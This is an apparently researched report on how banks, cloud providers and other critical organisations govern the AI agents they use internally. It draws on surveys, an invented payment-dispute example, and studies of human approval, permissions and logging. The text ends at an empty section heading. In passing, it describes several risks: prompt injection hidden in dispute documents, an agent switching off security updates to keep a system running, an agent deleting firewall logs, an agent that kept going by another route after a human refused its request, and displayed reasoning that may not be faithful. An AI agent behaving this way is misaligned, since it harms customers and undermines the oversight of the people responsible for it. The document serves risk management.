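# Outside oversight of the AI agents that banks, cloud providers and other critical organisations use internally

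## Which agents and which organisations are meant

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps and can act through software tools as well as produce text. Banks, cloud providers, power companies and public services increasingly run agents inside their own operations, for example to investigate a suspicious payment or repair a server. Customers do not use these agents directly, and few people outside the organisation can see what they do. Outside oversight lets outsiders find out, and lets some of them demand changes. It includes inspections by regulators, audits, contract terms between companies, and published accounts of failures.

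A critical organisation is one whose failure would interrupt a service that much of society depends on, such as payments, cloud computing, power or health care. After a workshop on AI in critical infrastructure, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that differences between operators in money, staff and data have a major effect on how they adopt AI and manage its risks. Responsibility inside a company can also be unclear. One participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives toss to each other. A company may therefore not have decided who is responsible for its agents when an outsider asks.

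### What makes a system an agent

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority CNIL, compares the definitions that European public bodies use. The European Commission requires that an agent take in information from its environment and carry out actions that may affect it. The British data protection regulator, the ICO, requires only that software can carry out tasks with varying degrees of autonomy, which would cover much ordinary automation. Its Spanish counterpart, the AEPD, requires a language model. Darous defines an agent by its ability to act on outside systems and change them. By that test, a program that summarises a customer's complaint is only generative AI, but it becomes an agent if it can also refund the customer.

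In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States describe how an agent works. A person gives the agent a goal (their example is to minimise a server's downtime), a trigger that starts it, and a set of permissions. The language model reads the situation and picks an action. It then writes a request to another program, such as an email server or a payment system, which executes it. The result goes back to the model, which picks the next action, and this repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. Some agents can also start other agents for parts of the task. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "agentic AI" only for coordinated groups of this kind, while the six agencies also use it for single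 agents.

Other programs carry out an agent's requests, so the permissions on those programs do much to limit the damage the agent can cause, however good or bad its model is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, included this idea in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework dated 4 November for its examiners, the employees who inspect banks. The OCC (2026) wrote that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. It suggests ranking each use by the consequences of failure, how much decision-making the bank has handed over and how closely people watch. Following a presidential order, the OCC now uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, and the phrase does not mean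 AI beyond human ability.

### Who builds, who uses, and what "internal" covers

The developer builds the model or system, and the deployer puts it to use. One company can be both, as when a cloud provider trains a model that its own engineers use. A bank usually falls somewhere in between. If its programmers connect a bought model to the bank's payment software, the bank has developed a system but not the model, and it may know very little about why the model behaves as it does. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), points out that many software vendors build their products on another company's AI, so a bank may depend on an AI supplier it has no contract with and has never heard of.

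Most research on internal deployment concerns a narrower situation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) use nearly the same definition. The latter treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act applies to such use at all. All three papers are about leading AI companies, which use their most capable models to write code and speed up research before anyone else has access to them.

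That definition is too narrow for banks and utilities, many of which buy their AI. Internal deployment has to mean an organisation's use of an agent in its own operations, by its own staff or systems, whether it built the agent or bought it. Stix and colleagues accepted that a company can use an off-the-shelf product internally, but set such products aside because their limited capabilities make severe harm less likely in most cases. That is reasonable for the dangers they study, which are loss of control over very advanced AI and a hidden accumulation of power. It is a poor guide to payments or electricity, where even a mediocre agent can do more harm than a brilliant one if it has wider permissions.

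Kwon and Casper write about developers. Their observations, including the three gaps they find in the law (unclear scope, assessments at fixed moments, and regulators' lack of information), may not hold for other organisations that the wider definition covers, such as a hospital that has licensed an agent from a vendor.

### How internal use differs from a public product

The plainest difference is in permissions, and this one does apply to organisations that buy their agents. A member of the public reaches a chatbot through an interface that limits what the chatbot can do and records what it does. The chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers or alter its production systems, meaning the live systems rather than test copies. An internal agent may be able to do both. Employees with the right access can also rewrite the agent's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. Kwon and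 Casper count this as a risk in itself, because a careless instruction can misdirect the agent as effectively as a malicious one. Buying the agent changes none of this, since an agent that investigates payments, for example, still has to open payment records.

In the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a hypothetical company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's permissions, including the ability to approve payments. This triggers no alarm because the logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions. This kind of weakness is old in computer security and does not require advanced AI.

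Kwon and Casper report that AI companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request, because these are more useful to researchers. A bank that buys a commercial model would normally receive a version with the supplier's restrictions in place, so it is probably better protected in this respect than the AI company.

Internal agents can also change more often than public products, which have versions and release dates partly because customers need them to stay compatible with their own systems. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools daily through February. By March it may be capable of things that no one assessed, although each change looked minor. If the company bought the agent, its own staff adjust the agent while the supplier adjusts the underlying model. Even the deployer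 can therefore fail to notice when its agent has changed substantially. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* warns that a vendor may add AI functions to an existing product without the bank understanding how the risk has changed.

Public products also have outside users, who notice faults. Their complaints reach regulators, as do the findings of researchers, journalists and competitors, regardless of what the company publishes. Internal deployment at a critical organisation seems to produce some of these signals too, although Kwon and Casper hold that it produces none. If a bank's agent sends money to the wrong account, the customer will complain, and if the agent runs on a widely sold model, other buyers may discover the same fault. But the customer cannot tell whether an agent, a clerk or older software made the mistake, and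 a regulator cannot tell from the complaints without asking the bank.

It is hard to say how large these differences are in practice. Kwon and Casper argue mainly from legal texts and AI companies' statements about themselves, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge a significant information gap about how companies use AI internally. The comparison is a persuasive argument about incentives and access, but it does not measure how often internal agents go wrong.

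### Who is outside, and what they want to know

Four kinds of outsider have a stake in a critical organisation's agents, and they do not need the same information.

A supervisor is a public authority, such as the OCC for banks, that continuously examines particular firms and can demand information from them. It wants to know whether a firm can keep its agents from harming customers or interrupting the service. An independent auditor wants to know whether the controls that the organisation describes exist and worked throughout the period under review. A business customer, such as a manufacturer that pays its suppliers through the bank, wants to know whether an agent can reach its data or stop its payments, and whether anyone will tell it when that happens. The public wants to know whether the service is dependable and, after a failure, what went wrong and who will put it right.

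An organisation that runs its own agents can also be an outsider to another organisation's agents. A bank has inside knowledge of its own agents, but it is a business customer of its cloud provider and has roughly as much access to the provider's agents as the provider agrees to give.

### An invented example: the payment-dispute agent

The bank in this example and its suppliers are fictional. The bank uses an agent to investigate disputed payments. When a customer reports that she never authorised a transfer, the bank holds the money while the agent opens the account history, compares the transfer with earlier ones, reads the messages and documents that both sides have sent, and recommends an outcome. The agent may also release a held payment to the recipient.

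The bank's agent runs on a model that the bank bought from an AI developer. A cloud provider hosts the model on its servers, and the provider's engineers use their own agent to maintain those servers. Both agents are internal deployments, and the bank's customers never deal with either.

The payment agent takes 20,000 actions a day, counting every record it opens. An employee who spent thirty seconds on each action would need about 167 hours to check one day's work, so the bank has to choose which actions people check. Some payments need human approval, which the OCC calls "human in the loop", meaning an employee must agree before the money moves. Everything else runs under human monitoring, or "human on the loop", in which the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

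Under the OCC's framework, this is a high-risk use of AI. Greenberg Traurig lists payment agents and systems that release fraud holds among those that examiners may look at more closely. The OCC also outlines four tiers of risk, which the law firm Jones Day summarises in *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy that can affect customers or money, and Tier 4 is for tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data. The payment agent belongs at or near Tier 1, although the OCC prescribes no scoring formula and the bank could argue for a lower tier if an employee approved every release. The six cyber security agencies are stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude releasing held payments.

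Suppose now that the agent releases a payment to a fraudster. The error could have started in any of four places.

One possible source of error is the bank's settings. An employee may have typed the release limit with an extra zero, or left the agent with access it needed only during a trial.

The model could have been the cause, because language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods and can act differently when given the same instruction twice. The developer may have updated the model the week before. Or the fraudster may have hidden an instruction to the agent in a document attached to the dispute, an attack known as prompt injection.

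The cloud provider's agent could have caused the error without touching the payment. If it restarted a server halfway through the investigation, the payment agent might have resumed with half of the evidence. Maintenance agents can also pursue a sensible goal in a harmful way. The six agencies describe an agent that is given the task of maximising a system's running time and switches off security updates because they require a restart. According to the National Law Review, the OCC encourages banks to consider whether they can see enough of what a provider's agents do.

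Finally, the person approving a request may have received two hundred similar ones that morning, each with a one-line summary and a button. The OCC cautions that a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and time to refuse, and that clicking a button does not amount to oversight.

All four errors look alike to the customer, who has lost the money, and they may look much the same to the bank. The six agencies describe a similar case, in which several agents approve payments together, a chain of small decisions produces a wrong result, and the records are too fragmented to show clearly which component was at fault. In the invented example, the bank has the settings and the approval record, the developer knows what changed in the model, and the cloud provider has its maintenance agent's log. Greenberg Traurig reads the OCC's framework as generally holding the bank accountable even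 when it hires others to build or host the technology. On that reading, the bank must answer to its supervisor for the payment, even though the records that explain it may belong to another company.

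## What critical organisations use their own agents for

Banks and cloud providers use agents mostly to write software, find and draft documents, and deal with security alerts. An agent that can release a held payment, like the one at the invented bank, still seems rare. Nearly all the public evidence comes from surveys and companies' own statements, which are fairly good evidence that agents are common but much weaker evidence of what those agents have permission to do.

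### How common agents are

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the consultancy McKinsey ran between 4 May and 8 June 2026. McKinsey asked respondents to what extent their organisation was using agents, which it defined as systems that act in the real world and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own. Of the 595 respondents at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

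The 40% covers every industry, including retailers and manufacturers. It counts individual respondents, so two employees of the same bank could both be included. Agents had spread furthest in internal functions. Among respondents from organisations of all sizes, 12% reported scaling them in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

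Surveys of financial firms give figures from 30% to 80%. The widest survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), covers firms, AI vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is based on a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in Britain. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes its sample. A Hong Kong news article, HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, reports a survey by the city's securities regulator.

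| Survey | Date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, from Tinkoff and colleagues | May to June 2026 | 595 people at large organisations in all industries | 40% report scaling agents |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Published April 2026 | 352 financial firms, including 203 fintechs | 52% are adopting agents, including 29% still at the pilot stage |
| Bank of England and FCA, from Legal 500 | Published 26 October 2026 | 105 UK firms that completed the full survey | 80% have deployed agents |
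| Hong Kong securities regulator, from HK01 | July to August 2026 | 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed Hong Kong companies | 30% use agents in their operations and another 25% are piloting them |

The figures differ partly because the Cambridge survey counts pilots and the Hong Kong survey does not. Including pilots raises the Hong Kong figure to 55%, close to Cambridge's 52%, while excluding them lowers Cambridge's to 23%. Cambridge also surveyed more fintechs than traditional institutions. Its figure is 57% for fintechs and 45% for traditional institutions, so 45% is probably the better estimate for banks.

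The British figure is the highest, and selection may partly explain why. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the survey was voluntary. Only 105 of the 196 firms that responded completed the full version, and firms with a lot of AI to report may have been more willing to complete it. Legal 500 cautions that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. The Hong Kong sample is smaller still. HK01's percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests that the regulator calculated them from the 20 groups. If so, 30% means six groups.

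None of these percentages gives the number of agents. A bank with one agent that summarises meetings and a bank with a thousand agents in its payment systems each count as one firm that has deployed agents. Firms could differ widely in how many agents they use, because AI use is concentrated. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the British survey and 62% of the systems that firms rated as highly important.

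### How much authority the agents have

An agent can have one of three levels of authority over a task. At the lowest, it only drafts, which includes recommending an action for an employee to carry out. At the middle level, it acts once a human approves. At the highest, it acts alone within limits. One agent can have different levels for different tasks. The invented bank's agent, for example, only drafts when it recommends the outcome of a dispute, but acts alone if it can release a small payment without asking.

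Most agents in the British survey are at the lowest level, where, according to Lewis Silkin, they recommend actions and people remain responsible for making decisions and carrying them out. Only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy, which is about two firms if the percentage refers to the 105 full responses. Firms were willing to use agents for internal productivity, coding and customer communications. They were reluctant to let agents approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments, and fewer than 10% expected agents to do any of these things, even counting planned deployments. A bank using the invented payment agent would therefore be in a small minority.

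A survey from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, seems to contradict this. In June 2026 it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Both results could be true, since "autonomy" might mean filing a document without asking or moving a customer's money. The British figures are more useful because they cover specific actions.

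They may still understate how much agents decide in practice, because firms described their own systems, and a firm can call an agent "decision support" even if its staff accept its recommendations without reading them. The FCA's *Mills Review*, published in July 2026, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

### What banks use agents for

Writing software is the most mature use. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 42% of financial firms had fully deployed AI in software engineering and another 33% were developing it. These figures cover AI of all kinds, including tools that only suggest the next line of code. Coding agents normally belong at the middle level of authority, because a programmer reviews the code before the bank uses it. The Centre warns, however, that manual review is becoming less effective because AI now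 produces so much code so quickly, which means a programmer's approval can become a much weaker check.

In the Cambridge survey, 57% of financial firms were at least piloting AI for fraud detection. Much of this is probably not agentic. Banks have long used statistical models that give each payment a risk score but do not open files, write to customers or hold payments. *Agents of Change* (2026), by the trade association techUK, reports live deployments in fraud, financial crime and payments, but it covers generative AI as well as agents, and a live deployment can have any of the three levels of authority.

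Customer checks are banks' checks on the identity and background of the people they serve. S&P Global describes how generative AI can compare voice recordings, passport images and transaction records to find signs of fraud, but does not name a bank that does this. There is even less evidence for sanctions alerts, which software raises when a name on a payment resembles one on a government list. The surveys' headline results group agents that clear these alerts, and agents that investigate disputed payments, with other AI, so they do not show what level of authority those agents have reached.

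JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report of 13 November. AI may still inform the decision, so for trading these firms appear to be at the lowest level or, if software places the order once a trader agrees, the middle one. One reason for caution is that, in a simulation by researchers at the Wharton business school, trading programs that repeatedly reacted to each other could drift into manipulating prices without communicating. Hong Kong's regulator found that firms there already use agents for some "trading-related activities", which could mean anything from research to placing orders.

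Banks also use AI in cyber defence. In the Hong Kong survey, 90% of firms were either using the most advanced AI models for this purpose or evaluating them. The figure does not separate these two groups, or show whether the AI only finds threats or can also respond to them, for example by disconnecting a server. American supervisors have been asking banks whether agents identify, prioritise and respond to threats, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

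### What cloud providers use agents for

Google's chief executive wrote on 22 April that AI generates 75% of all new code at the company and that engineers approve it (Pichai, 2026, *Cloud Next '26*). The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

Pichai's description puts this use at the middle level of authority. He does not define "AI-generated", which could include lines that a tool suggested while an engineer was typing, so the 75% does not measure how much agents do. He writes separately that engineers now direct "fully autonomous digital task forces", but does not say how much of the code these produce or what they can do unsupervised. In one of his two examples, agents and engineers together finished a complex code migration (moving software to a new system or version) six times faster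 than engineers alone could have done a year earlier. In the other, a team used Antigravity, Google's platform for building software with agents, to get from an idea to a prototype of the Gemini app for Mac computers in a few days. Google chose both examples, so they may not be typical.

404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes posts on an internal message board in which employees complain that AI is bad at writing code and makes their jobs harder. Jokes on a message board are weak evidence about the quality of the code, but they do raise the question of how much work engineers do to correct it before they approve it, which the 75% figure doesn't measure.

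Google also uses agents in security. Pichai writes that they automatically sort tens of thousands of threat reports each month and have cut the time needed to deal with threats by more than 90%. These agents seem to act alone within limits, since having employees approve each decision would lose most of the time saved. An agent that wrongly ranks a report as low priority can leave an attack unnoticed. Another Google agent, CodeMender, finds and fixes serious software flaws. If Google counts those fixes as new code, engineers approve them and CodeMender is at the middle level, although Pichai does not say so directly.

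Even a leading AI developer can depend on another company's agent for internal work. Some employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, may use Claude Code, a coding agent from rival developer Anthropic, according to a Business Insider report that The Decoder cites.

Of the agents a cloud provider uses internally, those that diagnose and repair live systems matter most to its customers, because a bad repair can interrupt many services at once. The evidence here comes from a company that sells such an agent. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports an interview with Venkat Ramakrishnan, president of NeuBird AI, at Amazon's cloud conference in December. Some of NeuBird's customers received millions of alerts a day before they bought its agent. The agent maps how a customer's services depend on each other, looks for the cause of a failure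 and calls in people when a problem requires human judgement.

Ramakrishnan also says that the agent can find a patch for a newly published security flaw and install it across the customer's systems in "milliseconds to seconds", subject to the customer's approvals. Nobody can read and approve a patch in milliseconds, so at that speed approval must mean a rule that the customer set in advance, and the agent is acting alone within limits. Ramakrishnan is describing what NeuBird offers, and names no cloud provider or other customer that has given the agent this authority. The interview was part of a broadcast by a paid media partner of the conference, though the partner states that sponsors have no editorial control.

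### Power, health and other services

Public evidence of particular deployments is weaker outside finance and technology. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, summarises reports from heads of security in energy, health care, finance, defence and IT. In all five sectors, they said organisations were adopting AI faster than they could govern it, and in one sector they said this was true even of a mature, well-funded programme with review boards. Clinton does not name any organisation or describe what its agents do, and his group used AI tools to find points of agreement among the reports.

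McKinsey's survey results on agents in health care come from 52 respondents at providers and insurers. Its 177 respondents in "energy and materials" may include many who do not work for power companies. A percentage from either group would be little evidence of whether an agent can change a patient's record or reroute electricity.

### What voluntary disclosure leaves out

Suppose the invented bank writes in its annual report that it "uses AI agents to investigate payment disputes, with human oversight". That would be true whether an employee approves every release or the agent releases all small payments by itself while one employee watches a screen. To tell which is the case, a reader would need to know how many agents the bank has, what they are allowed to do, how often they are wrong and how often staff overrule them.

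Companies rarely volunteer these facts. Google's post and the press account of JPMorgan's trading policy are typical of what reaches the public.

| What a reader might ask | Google, from Pichai | JPMorgan, from 凤凰网 |
|---|---|---|
| What do the agents do? | Write code, sort threat reports, fix software flaws | AI does not decide trades; no specific uses given |
| How many are there? | Not given | Not given |
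| What can they change without approval? | Not given, although sorting is automatic | Not given, apart from the limit on trading |
| Who approves their work? | Engineers, for new code | People, for trades |
| How often are they wrong? | Not given | Not given |
| How often do staff refuse or reverse their actions? | Not given | Not given |

The JPMorgan column comes from a news report, so the bank may have published more elsewhere. The Google column comes from the company's own post promoting its cloud business. Pichai calls Google "customer zero" for its own technology, meaning that its internal use helps develop and demonstrate products it sells. He therefore has much more reason to publish results that make the products look useful than to publish failures.

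The missing facts could change how a reader judges the published ones. Pichai writes that customers now ask how to manage thousands of agents, but he doesn't say how many Google uses. He reports that security agents save time, but not how many real threats they miss. If they sorted 30,000 reports a month and wrongly dismissed one in a thousand, they would miss 30 reports of real threats every month. The employees who did the job before might have missed more or fewer, but nobody outside Google can tell without both error rates.

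The number of interventions is just as important but easy to misread. If staff approve 99.9% of an agent's requests, the agent may be very reliable, or the staff may have stopped checking. Only a comparison with the agent's actual errors can show which is true.

Organisations have some good reasons not to publish details of their agents. A detailed list of permissions would help an attacker choose which agent to target, and a company may not want competitors to know how it has automated its work. These reasons apply less to totals. A bank could publish the number of agents that can move money, or the number of payments it had to reverse, without revealing how to attack any agent.

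Executives' statements to investors have similar limits as evidence. S&P Global analysed transcripts of earnings calls, presentations and conferences from about 550 banks. As of the third quarter of 2025, 43% of the banks had reported using AI internally, while only 9% had reported using it in systems that outsiders use. This supports the view that most bank AI is internal. But the analysis covers all AI, not just agents, relies on an AI tool to read the transcripts, and counts only what executives chose to mention. A bank that says nothing may have no agents or may think investors are not interested.

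Some facts are missing because the organisation itself does not know them. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms, and 76% of large institutions, found it difficult to measure the value of their AI. A firm that cannot measure what its AI achieves may not have reliable figures for its mistakes either. Measurement is harder when the firm buys its AI from a supplier. According to 凤凰网, suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms in the British survey considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A bank that wanted to tell the public everything about its agents would therefore often have to repeat what a supplier had told it.

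## How an organisation controls its own agents

A bank cannot review everything its agents do, so it relies on a series of controls, mostly software and records. For example, suppose a customer of the invented bank disputes a $4,000 transfer. The bank's payment-dispute agent concludes that the transfer was genuine and asks to release the held money to the recipient. The agent can release payments of up to $500 by itself, so an employee must approve this one.

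### The agent inventory

The agent inventory is the bank's list of its agents. Before the payment agent starts work, the team responsible for it records its purpose and owner, the model it runs on, the systems it can reach and what it may do there. The bank uses this entry to decide whether the agent may run, and later to judge whether it is still doing what the bank approved.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tells companies that supply agents in Europe to start with an exhaustive list of each agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Most agents share the same basic design, so the design reveals little about the risk. An agent that screens job applicants and one that writes code may be built alike but be subject to very different legal requirements. A bank that deploys an agent needs much the same list.

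The inventory fails if an agent is missing from it, perhaps because a team connected one without telling anyone, or if an entry is out of date. Suppose someone raises the payment agent's limit from $500 to $5,000 without updating the inventory. The $4,000 release would then go through without approval, while the bank's risk staff still believed an employee checked every payment of that size.

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial authorities, asked for comments on 12 "sound practices" for firms that use AI. The practices are options for boards and senior managers to choose from, not binding rules (FSB, 2026). One reply, *Response to Consultation*, came from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which promotes its own standard for agents. The reply lists changes that should make a firm reassess an agent, including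 a new model version, rewritten instructions, an extra tool and a different approval threshold. It recommends retesting only what the change affects, which seems realistic for agents that change every week.

### Identity and credentials

When the agent sends the payment software a request to release the money, it includes a credential, which is a secret key or token that proves which program sent the request. The payment software checks the credential and attaches the agent's identity to the request.

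Some organisations let an agent use an employee's login instead of giving it its own, which is quicker to set up because the employee already has access. The agent then gains every permission the employee has, whether or not it needs them. The employee's name also appears in the records beside actions they never saw, and the organisation cannot cut off the agent without locking the employee out too.

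Separate credentials can also fail. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies point to keys that organisations never change, share between several agents or protect poorly. A thief with such a key can act as the agent without triggering an alarm. AIUC recommends that every agent have a unique identity, with no more access than its task requires. A bank still has to name an employee who answers for the agent, because a program cannot be held to account.

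### Permission limits

The payment software has now identified the agent and its request. It compares the request with the agent's permissions, then allows it, refuses it or sends it to an employee.

The bank's spending limit is more reliable if the payment software enforces it than if it appears only in the agent's instructions. A model instructed not to release more than $500 would usually obey, but it could misread the instruction or fall victim to prompt injection. If the software enforces the limit, the model can still request a larger payment but cannot release it. Nannini and colleagues also want limits on an agent's permissions to be set outside the model.

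If an agent's permissions are too broad, people can use it to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. In one of the cyber security agencies' examples, a company lets an agent that installs software updates change almost any file. A dishonest employee with no special rights asks it to install an update and also tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. Software also has to check permissions at each request, because if it checks them only when the agent starts, the agent may keep a right that the organisation has since withdrawn.

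A limit on each payment does not stop a repeated error. If the agent wrongly released 200 payments of $400, the bank would lose $80,000 without anyone having approved a payment. A daily cap on the total would stop the losses sooner.

Even well-chosen permissions can miss violations that span several actions, because they usually apply to one action at a time. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Earlier in the task, a hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but sending the file would break the user's instruction. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from.

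### Human approval and its cost

An employee now sees the $4,000 request, the agent's recommendation and whatever evidence the screen displays. She approves or rejects the request, and the bank records her name, the time and ideally her reason.

Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that this decision belongs to the organisation that deploys the agent, not to the model's developer. The developer knows the model better, but doesn't know the bank's contracts, legal duties or customers, and doesn't bear the loss. This argument is persuasive for a single payment. Wang accepts that developers should keep strong authority over which dangerous capabilities they release. But final authority is less useful to a bank that knows little about the model, and most firms in the British survey relied on their suppliers' assurances.

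The bank also needs enough employees to review the actions it escalates. Suppose it escalates 5% of the agent's 20,000 daily actions, or 1,000 requests a day. At four minutes each, the reviews take about 67 hours a day, so the bank needs ten employees if each can spend seven hours a day on reviews. At 30 seconds each, the reviews take a little over eight hours, and two employees are enough.

An employee who has four minutes to review a payment can open the customer's account, see whether the customer has paid this recipient before, read the documents and write down a reason. If she has only 30 seconds, she can read the amount and the agent's summary, so she checks only whether the summary sounds plausible. It may well sound plausible even if the agent is wrong, because the same model wrote it. The shorter review saves about 58 hours a day by removing most of the independent checking.

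The bank could instead keep the four-minute reviews and escalate fewer actions. If it escalated 1% of actions, or 200 requests, review would take about 13 hours, which is work for two people. But 800 actions that once needed approval would then go ahead without it, so the bank would have to be good at picking the riskiest 200.

Another option is to approve the agent's plan once and let it carry out the steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this as one way to reduce fatigue. This approach would work badly for a payment dispute, because the right outcome depends on evidence the agent has not yet found when it makes the plan.

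### How well people catch agents' errors

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval screen matters. They divided 80 volunteers into four equal groups, gave each group a different screen, and asked every volunteer to approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
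| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

People who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Giving people more information accounted for most of the improvement. Arranging it better may have helped further, but the groups were so small that the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance.

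The results also show that time is not the only factor, since reviewers with the best screen decided faster than those with the full log. A bank that can give each request only 30 seconds of review would benefit from spending money on the screen. Even with that screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Better screens may also have a drawback, because reviewers who used them refused slightly more legitimate requests. Suppose 10 of the bank's 1,000 daily requests were unsafe and its employees performed like the volunteers. With the short description, they would approve five or six of the unsafe requests and wrongly refuse about 80 legitimate ones. With the best screen, they would approve two or three unsafe ones but wrongly refuse about 140 legitimate ones, and each of those refusals could leave a customer waiting for money. Real employees might do better because they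 know the work, or worse because people who rarely see a bad request get used to clicking yes.

Programmers can also miss faults that automatic checks don't reveal. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a fault that the checks did not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the fault in just 28 of 71 cases. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases they missed, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the work is right.

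Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This fits the idea that careful review takes time, although some of the extra minutes probably went into repairing the fault. Skill seemed to matter too. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did.

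The same study offers weak evidence that alertness fades quickly after an agent visibly fails. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but an employee who has just approved 200 correct requests may be even less likely to catch a fault.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. When they read the agent's step-by-step record, they missed small errors with large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but no more accurate. A bank that measured only its reviewers' speed, or asked them only whether they liked the display, would not have found out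 that their accuracy was unchanged.

Too many requests can also lead people to stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do, with some cases in both groups. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) reports that software practitioners may also approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it respected the limit. A bank should therefore decide what a refusal means. If an employee refuses to release the $4,000, the agent should stop trying to get it released, not just withdraw that request.

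All these studies used volunteers or software developers, not bank employees reviewing payments, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But they all show that a person's approval does not prove an action was safe. The bank could test its own reviewers by adding requests it knows are wrong and counting how many they refuse.

### The action log

The action log records what the agent was asked to do, what it did, with which permissions, and who approved it. For the $4,000 release, it should include the customer's report, the documents the agent opened, each request it sent to other software and each result, the $500 limit, the employee's decision and the movement of the money. With these entries, the bank can reconstruct the case months later.

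The log is often incomplete. It may contain the agent's final request but not the document that misled it, or it may record that an employee approved a release without showing what was on her screen. It may also cover only the bank's own systems.

There is some disagreement about whether to record the model's reasoning, the text in which it explains its steps. According to the technology news site TechInformed, the six cyber security agencies include internal reasoning among the things to monitor. AIUC prefers to rely on records of what the agent received and did, because the displayed reasoning may not match how the model reached its answer. The bank can follow both approaches by keeping the reasoning as a source of clues and using the record of actions as evidence. For example, the reasoning could suggest that a strange document influenced the agent, but the bank would need the log of opened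 files to prove that the agent had read it.

The bank also has to protect the log from the agent. TechInformed reports that the agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

### Monitoring and automatic alerts

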